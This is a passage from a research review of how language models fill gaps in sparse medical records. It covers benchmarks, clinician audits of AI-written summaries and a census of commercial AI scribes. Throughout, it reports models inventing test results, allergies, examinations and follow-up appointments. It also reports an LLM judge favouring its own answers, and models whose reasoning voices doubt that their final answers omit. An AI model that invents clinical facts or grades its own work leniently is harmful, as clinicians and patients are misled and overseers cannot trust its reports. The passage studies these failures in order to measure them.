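GPT-5.5 ranks second in the table when it grades its own answers and third when the other companies' models grade them. Part of this gap is general leniency, because GPT-5.5 passed more answers from every model than the other judges did on average. After adjusting for that, Afrasyab estimates that GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers by about 10 percentage points, though with 50 conversations this could be chance. Across all four companies, pairing each judge with its own company's model showed more favouritism than any of the other 23 possible pairings, which gives a p-value of 1 in 24, the smallest this test could produce.

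Afrasyab then had two independent clinicians grade 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them. The stricter clinician passed 52% and judged the other 48% overconfident. The LLM judges passed between 66% (Grok) and 84% (GPT-5.5) of the same answers, so the lowest estimate of overconfidence was 16%.

The clinicians also disagreed with each other, on 13 of the 50 answers, so it is not clear that the judges are wrong. The other clinician passed 70%, more than Grok did, and only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient. Afrasyab suggests that the clinicians may have been applying different but defensible policies, with one wanting the model to ask before advising and the other accepting conditional advice with the uncertainty stated. Still, where the judges and the stricter clinician disagreed, the judges were nearly always more lenient. Adding more judges gave little protection, since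 the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 answers that all four judges passed.

This disagreement should be smaller when the question is whether a record supports a sentence, because different views of good advice matter less there. Some would remain, because people also disagree about which inferences are reasonable. For conversations, overconfidence rates based only on LLM judges are probably too low.

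### When the missing fact makes no difference

It is not an error for a model to answer one of the 14 messages that are still answerable. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) is a test based on this principle, using scoring systems in which clinicians add up points.

One of these is CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. It gives two points for a previous stroke or mini-stroke, and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older. A total of two or more means high risk.

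Suppose the record doesn't show whether a woman of 80 has diabetes. If she has high blood pressure, she already has two points and is at high risk either way. If the record rules out all the other conditions, her total is either one or two, and nobody can tell which side of the line she falls on. In general, let S_min and S_max be the lowest and highest totals that the missing items allow, and let T be the threshold:

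The record settles the question if S_min ≥ T or S_max < T, and leaves it open if S_min < T ≤ S_max.

A faithful summary could therefore state that the woman with high blood pressure is at high risk of stroke, even though one item is missing. It could not state whether she has diabetes. A model that refused to draw conclusions whenever an item was missing would leave out useful information that the record supports.

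Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each only on scoring systems it had already explained correctly. With every item present, the models were almost always right. When missing items made the answer impossible to determine and the prompt asked only for a verdict, the models correctly answered "unable to determine" in between 11% (GPT-5.2) and 64% (Llama 4 Maverick) of cases.

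A physician classified 125 wrong answers by reading the models' reasoning in runs where the prompt asked them to work step by step. In 102 of them (81.6%), the model had assumed a plausible value for a missing item and used it to reach its answer. This is very close to gap-filling, and the next-word account predicts that the assumed values would be plausible. In a summary, the same error could do harm in two ways. The summary might state "no diabetes" as a fact, which a careful reader could at least check. Or it might report only "low stroke risk", without showing that this conclusion depends on an invented item.

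Telling the models to choose "unable to determine" when uncertain helped most of them, but some then did worse on the cases that the record settled. Llama 4 Maverick rose from 73% to 86% on the open cases but fell from 81% to 62% on the settled ones. Under the same instruction, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 50% to 67% on the open cases and stayed at 100% on the settled ones, and GPT-4o improved on both. Watanabe and colleagues' own results therefore don't support their conclusion that reducing premature answers "inevitably" produces more unnecessary abstention. Across models and prompts, accuracy on one kind of case tended to fall as accuracy on the other rose (a correlation of −0.45), but each model faced only about 30 cases of each kind, and some models seem able to improve on one without getting worse on the other.

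### Giving the model a chance to ask

Han, Young and colleagues (2026), in *PSEBench*, removed specific facts, which is a more careful deletion than cutting a message in half. Minnesota requires hospitals to report 29 kinds of serious event, such as certain injuries during care, and safety staff have to decide which incidents qualify. Han and colleagues generated incident reports and withheld the facts needed to make that decision, so that the remaining text was consistent with either verdict. Two patient-safety experts reviewed 30 of these reports and agreed that 29 could not be decided from the text.

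The models could question a simulated records system that held the missing facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked nothing on 9.4% of the 1,362 incomplete reports, Claude Opus 4.7 on 12.0%, GPT-5.5 on 16.0%, and GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, on 77.1%. The three models with specialist medical training gave a verdict without asking anything on 98.8% to 99.9% of the reports. Han and colleagues suspect that this kind of training favours confident single replies.

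Many of the unfounded verdicts were correct. GPT-OSS-120B asked no questions on 77.1% of the reports but gave the correct verdict on 67.9%. It must therefore have been right without the facts it needed on at least 45% of the reports. Scoring only the verdicts would count these as successes, just as a reader who later learned that the thyroid test was normal might think well of a summary that had made up that result.

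An experiment on summaries would need the same kind of deletion as this study, but a model that summarises a record usually has nobody to ask, so it would have to state that the information is absent. A model that doesn't ask hasn't necessarily invented a fact, because it may have reached its verdict without mentioning the missing one.

### Training models to reason

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that two models trained to do this were worse at noticing missing information than the ordinary models they came from. They tested the models on a benchmark that contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including maths and science problems from which they had deleted everything except the final question.

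The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on maths and science, where their training had made them more accurate on answerable problems. They often made up the missing context and solved the resulting problem. Their reasoning contained more doubt than their answers did. Giving one of the models, s1.1, more room to reason made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

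This fits the argument that rewarding right answers encourages guessing, since this kind of training usually rewards answers that a program can check. But it can't be the whole explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, a family of open models, through its stages of training. The models became much less likely to abstain on questions that lacked necessary context during the stage where they learned to imitate example answers, before any reward for correctness was introduced. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples may have included too few incomplete questions.

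All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the result doesn't establish that reasoning generally causes invention. What the training rewards or demonstrates is a more likely cause. In ClinDet-Bench, asking for step-by-step work raised the share of correct abstentions on the open cases in all eight models, including from 11% to 57% in GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.8 also reasons before it answers, and it had the lowest rate of confident answers to Afrasyab's cut messages.

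The worry for summaries is that a model could note in its reasoning that there is no second TSH result, then leave that out of what the clinician reads. AbstentionBench doesn't test this, since its questions call for answers rather than summaries, but it would be easy to test in a deletion study.

### Asking for something that may not be there

The wording of a prompt can imply that there is something to find. In *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs*, Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues (2023) gave two open models 40 patients' notes and asked about conditions the patients did not have. When a single prompt asked for a yes or no and the reasons together, Flan-T5 answered "No" for only 7.5% of the notes and Mistral-Instruct for 27.9%. When the researchers instead asked first for just a yes or no, and requested evidence only after a yes, both models answered "No" all 40 times.

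The models are old, but the large change still matters because the notes and the conditions were the same. It gives some support to the idea that a heading prompts a model to write something under it. Like the single prompt, a "Complications:" heading in a template calls for details without a first step to check whether there are any. The invented evidence was also plausible. In the same project's main evaluation, Flan-T5 cited "numbness and tingling in the arms and legs" as evidence for a possible diagnosis of demyelination (damage to the coating of nerve fibres), but the notes contained no such symptoms.

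The absence of information is easier to prove in a database. In *M3*, Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues (2025) connected models to a hospital database so that researchers could question it in plain English. They put 100 questions that could not be answered from the database to gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, and it correctly declined 69. Fifteen of the other 31 responses gave general medical knowledge, such as the side effects of the anaesthetic propofol. These are errors under the benchmark's rules, but they contain no invented information about a patient.

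In another 12 cases the model ran a working query and put the wrong name on the result. Asked for patients' invoice numbers, which the database does not hold, it returned the identifiers of billing events and labelled them invoice numbers. This is the part of the 31 that most resembles gap-filling, and it is a nasty version, because the numbers are real and a quick check would find them in the database. (The last four responses were misreadings or requests for clarification, and a request for clarification is arguably a good response.)

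Hospitals also report to registries, which collect the same details about every patient who has a certain procedure. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) had Claude models answer a registry's questions using patient records from two centres. The models had a standing instruction to answer when confident and decline when not. The researchers used three patients' records from the first centre to work out which documents each question needed, and 25 patients' records from the second to test the answers.

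At the second centre the models declined 43 of 4,214 questions. The rate was 0.2% for simple questions about drugs and events, where average accuracy was 96%. For questions about when something happened it rose only to 4.9%, although average accuracy had fallen to 62%. The models did decline more often where they were less reliable, then, but nowhere near often enough. (Two of the researchers work for Carta Healthcare, the company that ran the study, and the other two advise it.)

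Most of these errors are probably not gap-filling. Two trained abstractors, the people who normally fill in such forms, agreed on about 98% of the answers before discussing them, which suggests that the records usually contained enough to answer the questions. Matheson and colleagues think the hard questions were hard because the evidence was scattered across several documents that sometimes conflicted. An arrival time might differ between the ambulance notes and the triage notes, and a model that picks the wrong one has misread the record without inventing anything. A general instruction to decline when unsure had little effect, and this finding carries over to summaries. Such an instruction works only if the model is unsure and then declines to answer.

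A model can also invent patient information while collecting it. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* reports on OpenManus, an agent system that played the doctor in simulated consultations. In one set of scenarios, it invented patient statements or measurements 728 times, an average of 3.4 per scenario. Another model blocked 532 of these. If an invented measurement reached the notes, it would be especially hard to catch, because a later summary could repeat it and still be faithful to its source.

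### A false detail in the record

An experimenter can plant false information rather than delete what is there, and observe what the model does with it. In a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*, Omar and colleagues planted one false detail in each of 300 vignettes, or short descriptions of a patient.

The results of such experiments need careful interpretation because repeating planted information is different from filling a gap. If a vignette mentions a blood test that does not exist, a summary that repeats the test's name is faithful to the source, even if it makes little medical sense. If the summary also gives a result, or explains what the test showed about the patient's liver, the model has filled a gap. A rate that combines the two measures how readily models go along with false information, and it could be high for a model that never adds anything of its own.

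HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes a similar but much larger experiment. Researchers gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing health misinformation. For some prompts, they inserted a single false recommendation into a real hospital discharge note. Eyal Klang of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, one of the researchers, warned that a model can repeat such a recommendation as though it were standard care. In his view, how a claim is written influences the models more than whether it is correct.

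That is a risk for the amiodarone patient, because an invented sentence such as "Thyroid function returned to normal" reads exactly like part of a discharge note.

### When the chart does contain the answer

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) seems at first to contradict much of this. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues asked nine models 508 questions about real patients' charts, using five methods of supplying the notes. They checked the responses to a random sample of 50 questions and found that 99.2% of the facts in them were faithful to the chart.

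Omission was far more common. The best combination of model and method recovered 78% of the facts in the reference answers, and the worst recovered 28%. LLM judges tend to overlook omissions (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026), but here the judge had a list of facts to look for. Clinicians can reasonably choose different facts, and Cahoon and colleagues also found that comparing a response with a single reference answer underestimates the models, so the true figures are probably somewhat better.

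The way the questions were written explains the apparent contradiction. Cahoon and colleagues had a model extract facts from each chart and then write questions that those facts would answer. Physicians reviewed these, and the team dropped the questions that failed. Every question therefore had an answer in the chart, so the models had no gaps to fill. The 99.2% is good evidence that recent models rarely invent facts when there is plenty to report, but it shows very little about what they do when a record stops at "recheck".

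However, leaving notes out can also create a gap. The charts behind this benchmark had a median of 400 notes per patient, often too many for a model to read at once, so some of the methods passed on only the notes that seemed relevant. If the search step misses the note with the repeat thyroid result, the model writing the summary receives a sparse record even though the patient's chart is complete. It may then invent a result. It may instead write that the record contains no repeat test, as a careful model should when it is given none, but that statement would be false.

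## Summaries checked line by line by clinicians

Clinicians who check an ordinary summary don't know in advance which facts are missing from the record, as the researcher does in a deletion experiment. They look for each statement in the source and mark it as an error if they can't find support for it. To find omissions, they check the source against the summary. Two people usually check each document separately, and a senior colleague settles their disagreements. The work is slow and the samples are small, but the summaries are the kind doctors would read and sign.

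*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates. Nearly all the models covered below date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since replaced them, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. The location of errors within a summary has probably changed less than their number.

### Thirteen thousand sentences

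The figure of 1.47% comes from Asgari and colleagues, who had GPT-4 write notes from 25 mock primary-care consultations under different set-ups. The 18 set-ups produced 450 notes, containing 12,999 sentences. Clinicians wrote the notes in one set-up, so the total seems to include 25 that no model produced. The team recruited 50 doctors, and two of them checked each sentence against the transcript.

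The clinicians marked 191 sentences as hallucinations. Of these, 82 were fabrications, 56 denied something that had come up in the consultation, 33 mixed up the context, and 20 asserted a cause that nobody had suggested. The fabrications, which are the closest to gap-filling, make up 0.63% of all sentences.

One note contains the line "Urgent referral to emergency department for further evaluation and management", although nobody in the transcript mentions a referral. The doctors graded this as major, meaning that it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. They graded an invented plan of rest and Advil as minor. Another note treats missing information as a negative finding by recording no stiffness or loss of motion in the joints, when the only joint anyone had discussed was the neck. The doctors graded this as minor too.

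Of the 191 hallucinations, 84 (44%) were major. The plan section had the most major hallucinations, at 21% (apparently of all hallucinations), followed by the assessment at 10.5% and the symptoms at 5.2%. The plan is the closest thing to an ending in such a note, because the consultation finishes before anyone knows how the patient will fare.

Omissions were more common than hallucinations. The doctors found 1,712 transcript sentences whose content was wrongly left out of the note, and graded 286 of these omissions (16.7%) as major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are the more dangerous error. That is true when comparing individual errors, but major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The published omission rate of 3.45% also makes omissions look rarer than they were, because its denominator includes every sentence in the transcript, even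 "Okay" and "Right". There were about 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations per note.

All seven authors list Tortus AI, a London company, as an affiliation, and the first prompts they tested came from its own product. The company has an interest in reporting a low hallucination rate, though the pooled rate of 1.47% includes set-ups that the team tried and rejected. In one of these, GPT-4 listed the facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Its 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, over a quarter of the total. The best set-up produced three in 25 notes. The pooled rate is therefore an average over good and bad ways of using one model, not the rate that any doctor using the product would have seen.

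### From sentences to notes

Doctors sign whole notes, and a rate per sentence is hard to apply to a note. If each sentence has a probability p of containing a hallucination, and errors are independent of each other, the chance that a note of n sentences contains at least one is:

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.0147, this gives 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26%, for a note of 20 sentences, and about 35% for a note of 29 sentences, the average length in the study.

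However, errors are not independent. A model that invents a referral may also invent the reason for it, and a confusing consultation can produce several mistakes in one note. The error rate also depends on the set-up. The worst set-up averaged more than two hallucinations per note, and the best averaged about one in every eight notes.

When errors cluster, the same number of them affects fewer notes. A 20-sentence note contains 0.29 hallucinations on average, which would affect 29% of notes if no note had more than one, but only about 10% if they always came in threes. The estimate of 26% is therefore close to the highest value possible at that sentence rate. When errors cluster, a doctor who finds one invented sentence also has good reason to check the rest of the note more carefully.

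### Appointments that nobody made

The most informative study for sparse records is *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sampled 100 adult visits to a San Francisco emergency department, all ending in discharge, and had GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 summarise the clinician's note. The prompt included the instruction "Do not include any additional information not present in the note."

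Two emergency-medicine residents checked each summary. They counted a statement as an inaccuracy if the note contradicted it or it was otherwise untrue, and as a hallucination if the correct information wasn't in the note. These categories roughly match contradictions and unsupported statements. Of GPT-4's summaries, 10% contained an inaccuracy, 42% contained a hallucination, and 47% left out something relevant. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 36%, 64% and 50%.

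Most of the hallucinations were in the plan or in the section for other events. The reviewers' comments on GPT-4's summaries show what it added:

| What GPT-4 added | Count |
|---|---|
| Text in place of a redaction | 15 |
| Outpatient specialist follow-up | 11 |
| Advice on when to return to the emergency department | 7 |
| Follow-up with the patient's primary-care doctor | 3 |
| Other follow-up instructions | 3 |
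| A plan for medication | 3 |
| Treatment in the department | 3 |
| A diagnosis, a cause or a symptom | 3 |

The 15 redactions amount to an accidental deletion experiment. Before the researchers used the notes, software had removed details that might identify patients, and it sometimes removed clinical words as well. GPT-4 wrote over the holes. In one summary it filled a gap with "headache". In another it reported a diagnosis of vertigo, probably from a stroke, in a patient who had a migraine. An attending physician later scored every GPT-4 error for potential harm, from 0 to 7, and gave this one a 6, the highest score in the study. (The study doesn't report how many redactions GPT-4 left alone, so there is no rate to compare with the deletion experiments.)

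Of the other 33 hallucinations, 27 concerned what should happen after the patient went home. One summary listed follow-up with both rheumatology and neurology, neither of which was in the note. GPT-4 was filling gaps here, despite the instruction not to add anything.

Williams and colleagues treat these additions as a fairly minor problem, noting that the invented instructions often suited the patient, as though they came from standard advice for the diagnosis. If errors involving redactions, follow-up instructions and return advice are excluded, the share of GPT-4 summaries with no errors of any kind rises from 33% to 47%. Hallucinations also had a low average harm score of 0.42, compared with 0.67 for omissions and 0.70 for inaccuracies.

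That seems reasonable for advice to come back if the pain gets worse, but less convincing for appointments. A family doctor who reads about a neurology appointment that does not exist may well not make a referral, however suitable the appointment would have been.

Some inaccuracies also involved plans. Two summaries gave an interim plan as the final one, and one reported that the patient had received acetaminophen (paracetamol) when a clinician had only prescribed it. Three got follow-up details wrong, including one that told a patient to arrange appointments the hospital had already booked.

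The 48 hallucinations were spread over 42 summaries, so there was little sign of clustering here. This may partly reflect how the reviewers recorded them, since the two invented clinics above appear in a single comment.

### Follow-up dropped, follow-up distorted

A model can also omit real follow-up while adding details that the record doesn't contain. Das and colleagues counted both kinds of error in 100 summaries of hospital discharge reports from each of seven small open models. Unsupported facts ranged from 46 for DeepSeek-v2 to 150 for Phi3, and contradictions from 25 for Gemma 2 to 111 for Phi3.

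The models covered follow-up worst. They fully captured the reasons for admission in 70% to 83% of cases and the main events in 56% to 70%, but the follow-up in only 29% to 55%. Another model, Falcon, distorted the follow-up in one summary, writing that a biopsy of a shoulder mass "is recommended" when the hospital had already rescheduled one.

Phi3 covered follow-up best and also made the most errors. Length explains much of this apparent trade-off between completeness and faithfulness. Phi3's summaries averaged 1,695 characters, despite a limit of 1,000, while LLaMA 3.1's averaged 674. Per 1,000 characters, Phi3 made about 1.5 errors and LLaMA 3.1 about 1.7.

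These figures warrant more caution than those from the emergency department because GPT-4 scored the coverage of follow-up, and the paper does not report that clinicians checked the hallucinations.

Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the healthcare AI company Mendel checked 50 summaries by GPT-4o and 50 by Llama 3. TechTarget's *Framework to help detect healthcare AI hallucinations* lists their five categories of error about medical events: patient information, history, diagnoses and procedures, instructions about medicines, and follow-up. In MedCity News' *How Often Do LLMs Hallucinate When Producing Medical Summaries?* (2024), one of the researchers said that errors about symptoms, diagnoses and medicines were the most frequent, whereas in the emergency department, errors about follow-up were the most common.

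The number of errors is hard to establish. MedCity News reports 327 medical-event errors for GPT-4o and 271 for Llama 3, while Mendel's announcement (2024) reports 21 and 19. The smaller figures might count summaries and the larger ones individual errors, but then 21 of GPT-4o's summaries would have contained an average of nearly 16 such errors each and the other 29 none. Mendel also sells the detection software that the study tested. The study's error categories are useful, but its totals are too uncertain to use.

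### How the procedure turned out

A thrombectomy is an operation to pull a clot out of an artery in the brain. Its report includes a definite outcome, the restored blood flow, which radiologists grade with the TICI score from 0 (none) to 3 (complete). In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 1,900 thrombectomy reports from the Charité hospital in Berlin to turn the detailed findings into the short impression at the end. A radiology resident then compared the four best models' output on another 100 reports with the findings, and took discrepancies to a senior neuroradiologist.

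The findings for 83 of these reports included a TICI score, which a model could have copied. The four models got it completely right in 66% to 71% of cases. Between 23% and 25% of each model's summaries contained a hallucination. Most hallucinations named the wrong artery or side of the brain, which is closer to misreading than gap-filling. But one summary described a successful procedure as unsuccessful, and one model twice gave incorrect details of the time from the start of the procedure to restored blood flow.

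The summaries in one published example contain two errors about the outcome. The source report describes a small bleed during the procedure that stopped by itself. All four models' summaries omitted the bleed and wrongly stated that there had been no complication. The findings in the same report gave no TICI score, but the models supplied scores, which differed from each other.

Eminovic and colleagues regard working out a missing score as a useful ability, and it can be when the findings support the score. For example, a score of 3 follows from full blood flow in every branch. But if the findings don't describe the flow in enough detail, the score is invented, and a reader of the summary can't tell the difference. The prompt defined every grade and included an instruction to pay particular attention to the score, but no instruction for reports without one. The 17 reports with no score would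 have been the most interesting test of gap-filling, but the published accuracy figures exclude them.

### Comparisons with clinicians' own summaries

Clinicians also write things that the source doesn't support, as the doctors in Boston did in their discharge instructions. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, clinicians' notes from the mock consultations contained slightly more major hallucinations but fewer omissions than the notes GPT-4 wrote with one of the best prompts. A model's error rate is therefore more informative when compared with the rate for people doing the same task.

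The largest comparison with blinded clinicians is less informative about invented details than it first appears. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) collected 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital. In each pair, a physician had written one summary and GPT-4o had written the other through a tool in the hospital's Epic records system. Eight clinicians took part, and two of them rated each pair without being told which summary was which.

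Both raters said they would trust the physician's summary for routine use in 95.5% of cases, and GPT-4o's in 85.3%. Both rejected GPT-4o's summary in nine cases and the physician's in none. The median correctness score was 5 out of 5 for both GPT-4o and the physician. GPT-4o scored lower on completeness. Of its 20 least complete summaries, ten lacked the clinical course and nine lacked the management plan. Its summaries averaged 124 words, compared with 204 for the physician's.

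The raters identified no hallucinations, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because they didn't have access to the patients' full records. They could notice an invented detail only if it was implausible or clashed with the other summary. Gap-filling produces believable text, so an invented sentence such as "thyroid function returned to normal" would probably go unnoticed.

In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of 70 simulated primary-care records and found 11 errors in those written by AI. They labelled only one as a hallucination, and it closely resembles the amiodarone case. The summary mentions a decision to increase a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control". In the record, the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat HbA1c, a blood test of long-term sugar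 control, "had not been done yet". The reason given in the summary presupposes a test result without stating one, and the rater caught the error by going back to the full record.

*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of summaries field by field for 401 babies admitted to a neonatal intensive care unit in India. There were 72 possible fields, such as the duration of antibiotics or the result of an eye examination. The table shows how many errors of each kind the two sets contained.

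| Error | Model's summaries | Clinicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 1,010 | 2,703 |
| Unsupported assertion | 31 | 54 |
| Contradiction | 43 | 112 |

GPT-4o mini wrote the model's summaries and also did the scoring, which weakens the evidence for the model's apparently clear advantage. Clinicians helped design and validate the list of fields but did not score any summaries. The team also revised the prompts over 15 rounds, using the omissions that the scorer reported, so the prompts were in effect tuned to the test. The clinicians were writing ordinary discharge summaries, and 1,032 of their omissions were in the vital signs section, where they often left out blood pressure.

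The scoring may also have missed the errors that matter most for sparse records. Singh and colleagues compared scores only for fields where the record had enough evidence. If they counted errors the same way, details invented for a field the record didn't cover would not be among the 31.

The paper's discussion attributes the model's lower score for avoiding hallucinations (0.692, against 0.738 for clinicians) to the model extrapolating from sparse documentation, particularly about the brain and the eyes. That would be direct evidence of gap-filling. However, in the paper's results the model scored well above clinicians on this measure (0.95 against 0.78), and it is unclear where the discussion's figures come from.

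### Records chosen for completeness

Most of these studies provide little evidence about sparse records because of how the researchers chose their samples. Williams and colleagues excluded notes that lacked a proper history, examination or plan. Singh and colleagues excluded babies whose records had no birth weight, vital signs, nutrition, medication or discharge data. In the Dutch hospital, only 300 of the 1,065 patients discharged that week had a finalised letter, so the researchers could not include the others in the comparison. These rules are sensible for testing whether a model can summarise a good record, but they exclude many of the records that would give it the most gaps to fill.

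Nobody counted the gaps even in the records that remained. The emergency-department reviewers found 14 cases of invented follow-up with a specialist or primary-care doctor in 100 summaries. Suppose, for illustration, that each case was in a different summary. If 80 of the original notes already included arrangements for follow-up, GPT-4 invented it in 14 of the 20 notes without any, or 70%. If only 20 notes included them, the figure would be 14 out of 80, or about 18%. The rate among notes with a gap is the one that matters for a patient whose record ends at "recheck", and the published counts are compatible with either figure.

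## Audits of products in use

Researchers chose the model and wrote the prompt for most of the summaries that clinicians have checked line by line. Hospitals and surgeries, though, usually buy a finished product and may know little about what is inside it. When Fox and colleagues tested three commercial AI scribes in the summer of 2026, they could not get a version number for any of them.

Fox and colleagues have probably made the most detailed count so far of the errors such products make. The researchers themselves ran the consultations through scribes that are on sale, so the notes don't come from live clinics.

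### A census of three scribes

The census covers 142 consultations. Fifty-seven are recorded UK primary-care consultations between real clinicians and actors, and 45 are simulated visits to US clinics. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C received audio. Scribe A received transcripts and produced two notes for each, using two templates. In total, the scribes produced 565 notes.

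Claude Opus 5 searched every note for errors twelve times. In each of eleven searches, it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or invented content, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It found 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue.

Two models, Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, then challenged each proposed error. Both had the full note and transcript, and were told to reject the error if there was any defensible reason to. They agreed to reject 4,663 and keep 423. A third model, GPT-5.4, decided the 812 they disagreed on and kept 195. That left 618 findings, about one in ten of the proposed errors.

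At least one finding survived in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The planted details do not explain this rate, since it was 17% for the consultations that the researchers wrote, compared with 43% for the UK recordings and 28% for the US visits. The rates for the three products ranged from 21% to 42%, but Fox and colleagues warn against ranking them, partly because one product received text while the others received audio.

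Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which errors had survived. A physician on the research team judged 20 of 21 surviving findings genuine, and a clinician outside the study judged 12 of 12 genuine. The samples also contained 13 errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 genuine. In total, they accepted 45 of 46 items. The models may have applied a stricter standard than a doctor would, and a rerun with a gentler instruction did produce a far higher count. Clinicians may also tend to accept an error once somebody has pointed it out. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't separate these explanations.

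The researchers build commercial tools for evaluating AI, so they have an interest in showing that scribes need evaluating. They used none of their own products in the study, and they published every finding with the matching transcript quotes, so outsiders can check the findings.

### Where the recording was silent

Fox and colleagues sorted the findings into 17 groups by the similarity of their descriptions, leaving 55 findings ungrouped. The largest group, with 111 findings, concerns allergies and medicines, and includes both lost and invented information. In another 53 findings, the clinician told the patient a working diagnosis and Scribe A left it out of the note. Nine of the groups mostly involve notes that turn something unsaid, unknown or undecided into a fact:

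| What the note did | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied a name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient who gives his name as John Smith becomes a 32-year-old woman |
| Turned a relative time into a date | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes August 9, 2026 |
| Reported an examination on a remote consultation | 42 | 10 | A telephone call has findings under physical examination |
| Recorded a planned test as done | 32 | 11 | An ECG still to be arranged becomes one performed that day |
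| Added or reversed details of a symptom | 28 | 12 | The symptoms affect the patient's sleep, which nobody mentioned |
| Supplied a year for a vague onset | 21 | 2 | "Last December" becomes December 2025 |
| Added advice or denials | 20 | 8 | A question about earlier advice becomes advice given |
| Recorded options as prescriptions or orders | 14 | 4 | A choice between two antibiotics becomes two prescriptions |
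| Entered unmeasured or garbled values as vital signs | 13 | 4 | A temperature taken at home becomes a clinic reading of 13.7°C |

These nine groups hold 307 findings, about half of the total. This is only a rough measure of gap-filling, because the groups are loose and several searches could find the same error. For instance, the 42 findings about examinations come from about 13 separate errors. Fox and colleagues estimate that all 618 findings come from about 265 separate errors, although another method of grouping gives 352 to 529. Counting the same error more than once doesn't affect the share of notes with at least one finding.

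The clearest cases are ten consultations in which the transcript shows that nobody could have examined the patient, yet the notes report examination findings. The products recorded the history, which is what the patient said, as what the clinician observed, so they didn't necessarily make up the symptoms. A later doctor who reads about a rash under "Examination" will assume that a colleague saw it. One would expect such notes if a heading prompts a model to write something under it. But Fox and colleagues couldn't tell from the census how often a product left the examination section empty, because they had no reliable list of which other consultations were remote.

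The aspirin allergy may be the most dangerous entry. In a consultation about chest pain, the clinician asks about allergies, but the patient's answer is inaudible on the recording. Scribe B's note still records a definite aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who trusted the note might withhold it.

However, few people are allergic to aspirin, and "Gemzar" is an unlikely name for a patient, so the idea that models write the most likely answer explains these two notes poorly. Speech recognition errors might explain them better. Scribes B and C convert speech to text before writing a note, and the census compares the finished note with the researchers' transcript, not the product's own. If the product's speech recognition turned a muffled answer into "aspirin", the note could have accurately reflected the text it was based on.

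The counts provide weak evidence for this. Scribe A, which received text, wrote half of the notes but accounts for only 10 of the 93 findings about identity. The evidence is weak because Scribe A is a different product with different templates. Mishearing can't explain a note that records a physical examination during a telephone call.

The dates are weaker examples of invention. A scribe in a clinic has the current date and can reasonably work out the date of "yesterday". In the census, the products worked it out from the day the researchers ran the recording, so the result was bound to look odd. The models that challenged the errors rated only 2 of these 44 findings as highly important. "Last December" is a better example, because the year in the note is hard to reconcile with the age the patient gave.

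For a record that ends at "recheck", the most important errors are those that report a plan as a completed act. Two groups of findings are of this kind, planned tests and optional prescriptions, and together they contain 46 findings from all three products. A grading model judged 44 of them critical, meaning that the error could plausibly change what a clinician does or affect the patient's safety. The count is probably too low. The challengers upheld only 25 of the 552 proposed errors in which a note presented a plan or possibility as done or definite, the lowest share for any kind of error. A model told to look for excuses can usually find one when the note has only changed "will have" to "had".

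Invented advice is similar. For example, a clinician asks whether a previous doctor discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note records that this clinician explained them. The next doctor may then skip a conversation that the patient still needs. The same group includes negative answers to questions that nobody asked. A separate group of 16 findings consists of contradictions, which can look much the same in a note. For example, the patient reports inflamed knees and the examination finds swelling and redness, but the note records that the patient denied both.

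### What a patient record would and would not supply

Fox and colleagues describe the products as filling unknowns instead of flagging them. This description fits every finding they made about identity, but it is not a rate. Their method could hardly have counted the unknowns that the products flagged, because they searched for errors, and a note that reads "name not audible" contains none.

None of the products had access to a patient record. In many clinics the record would supply the patient's name and sex, so the census may overstate how often the products invent these details. Fox and colleagues therefore recalculated the share of all 565 notes that had at least one finding. It was 27.3% when they excluded invented identities and 24.8% when they also excluded converted dates. Only 37 of the 177 flagged notes had no other findings.

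They warn against treating 24.8% as the rate for a scribe connected to a record. The calculation assumes that the record would prevent every error of these two kinds and no other errors, and neither assumption is likely to hold exactly.

A record would also fill the easiest gaps, such as the patient's name. It wouldn't show whether the patient went on to have the ECG, or what a clinician would have found by examining a patient who was only on the phone. Those gaps would remain in a scribe connected to the record, and they are more like the missing thyroid result than an inaudible name is.

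### Tools inside hospital systems

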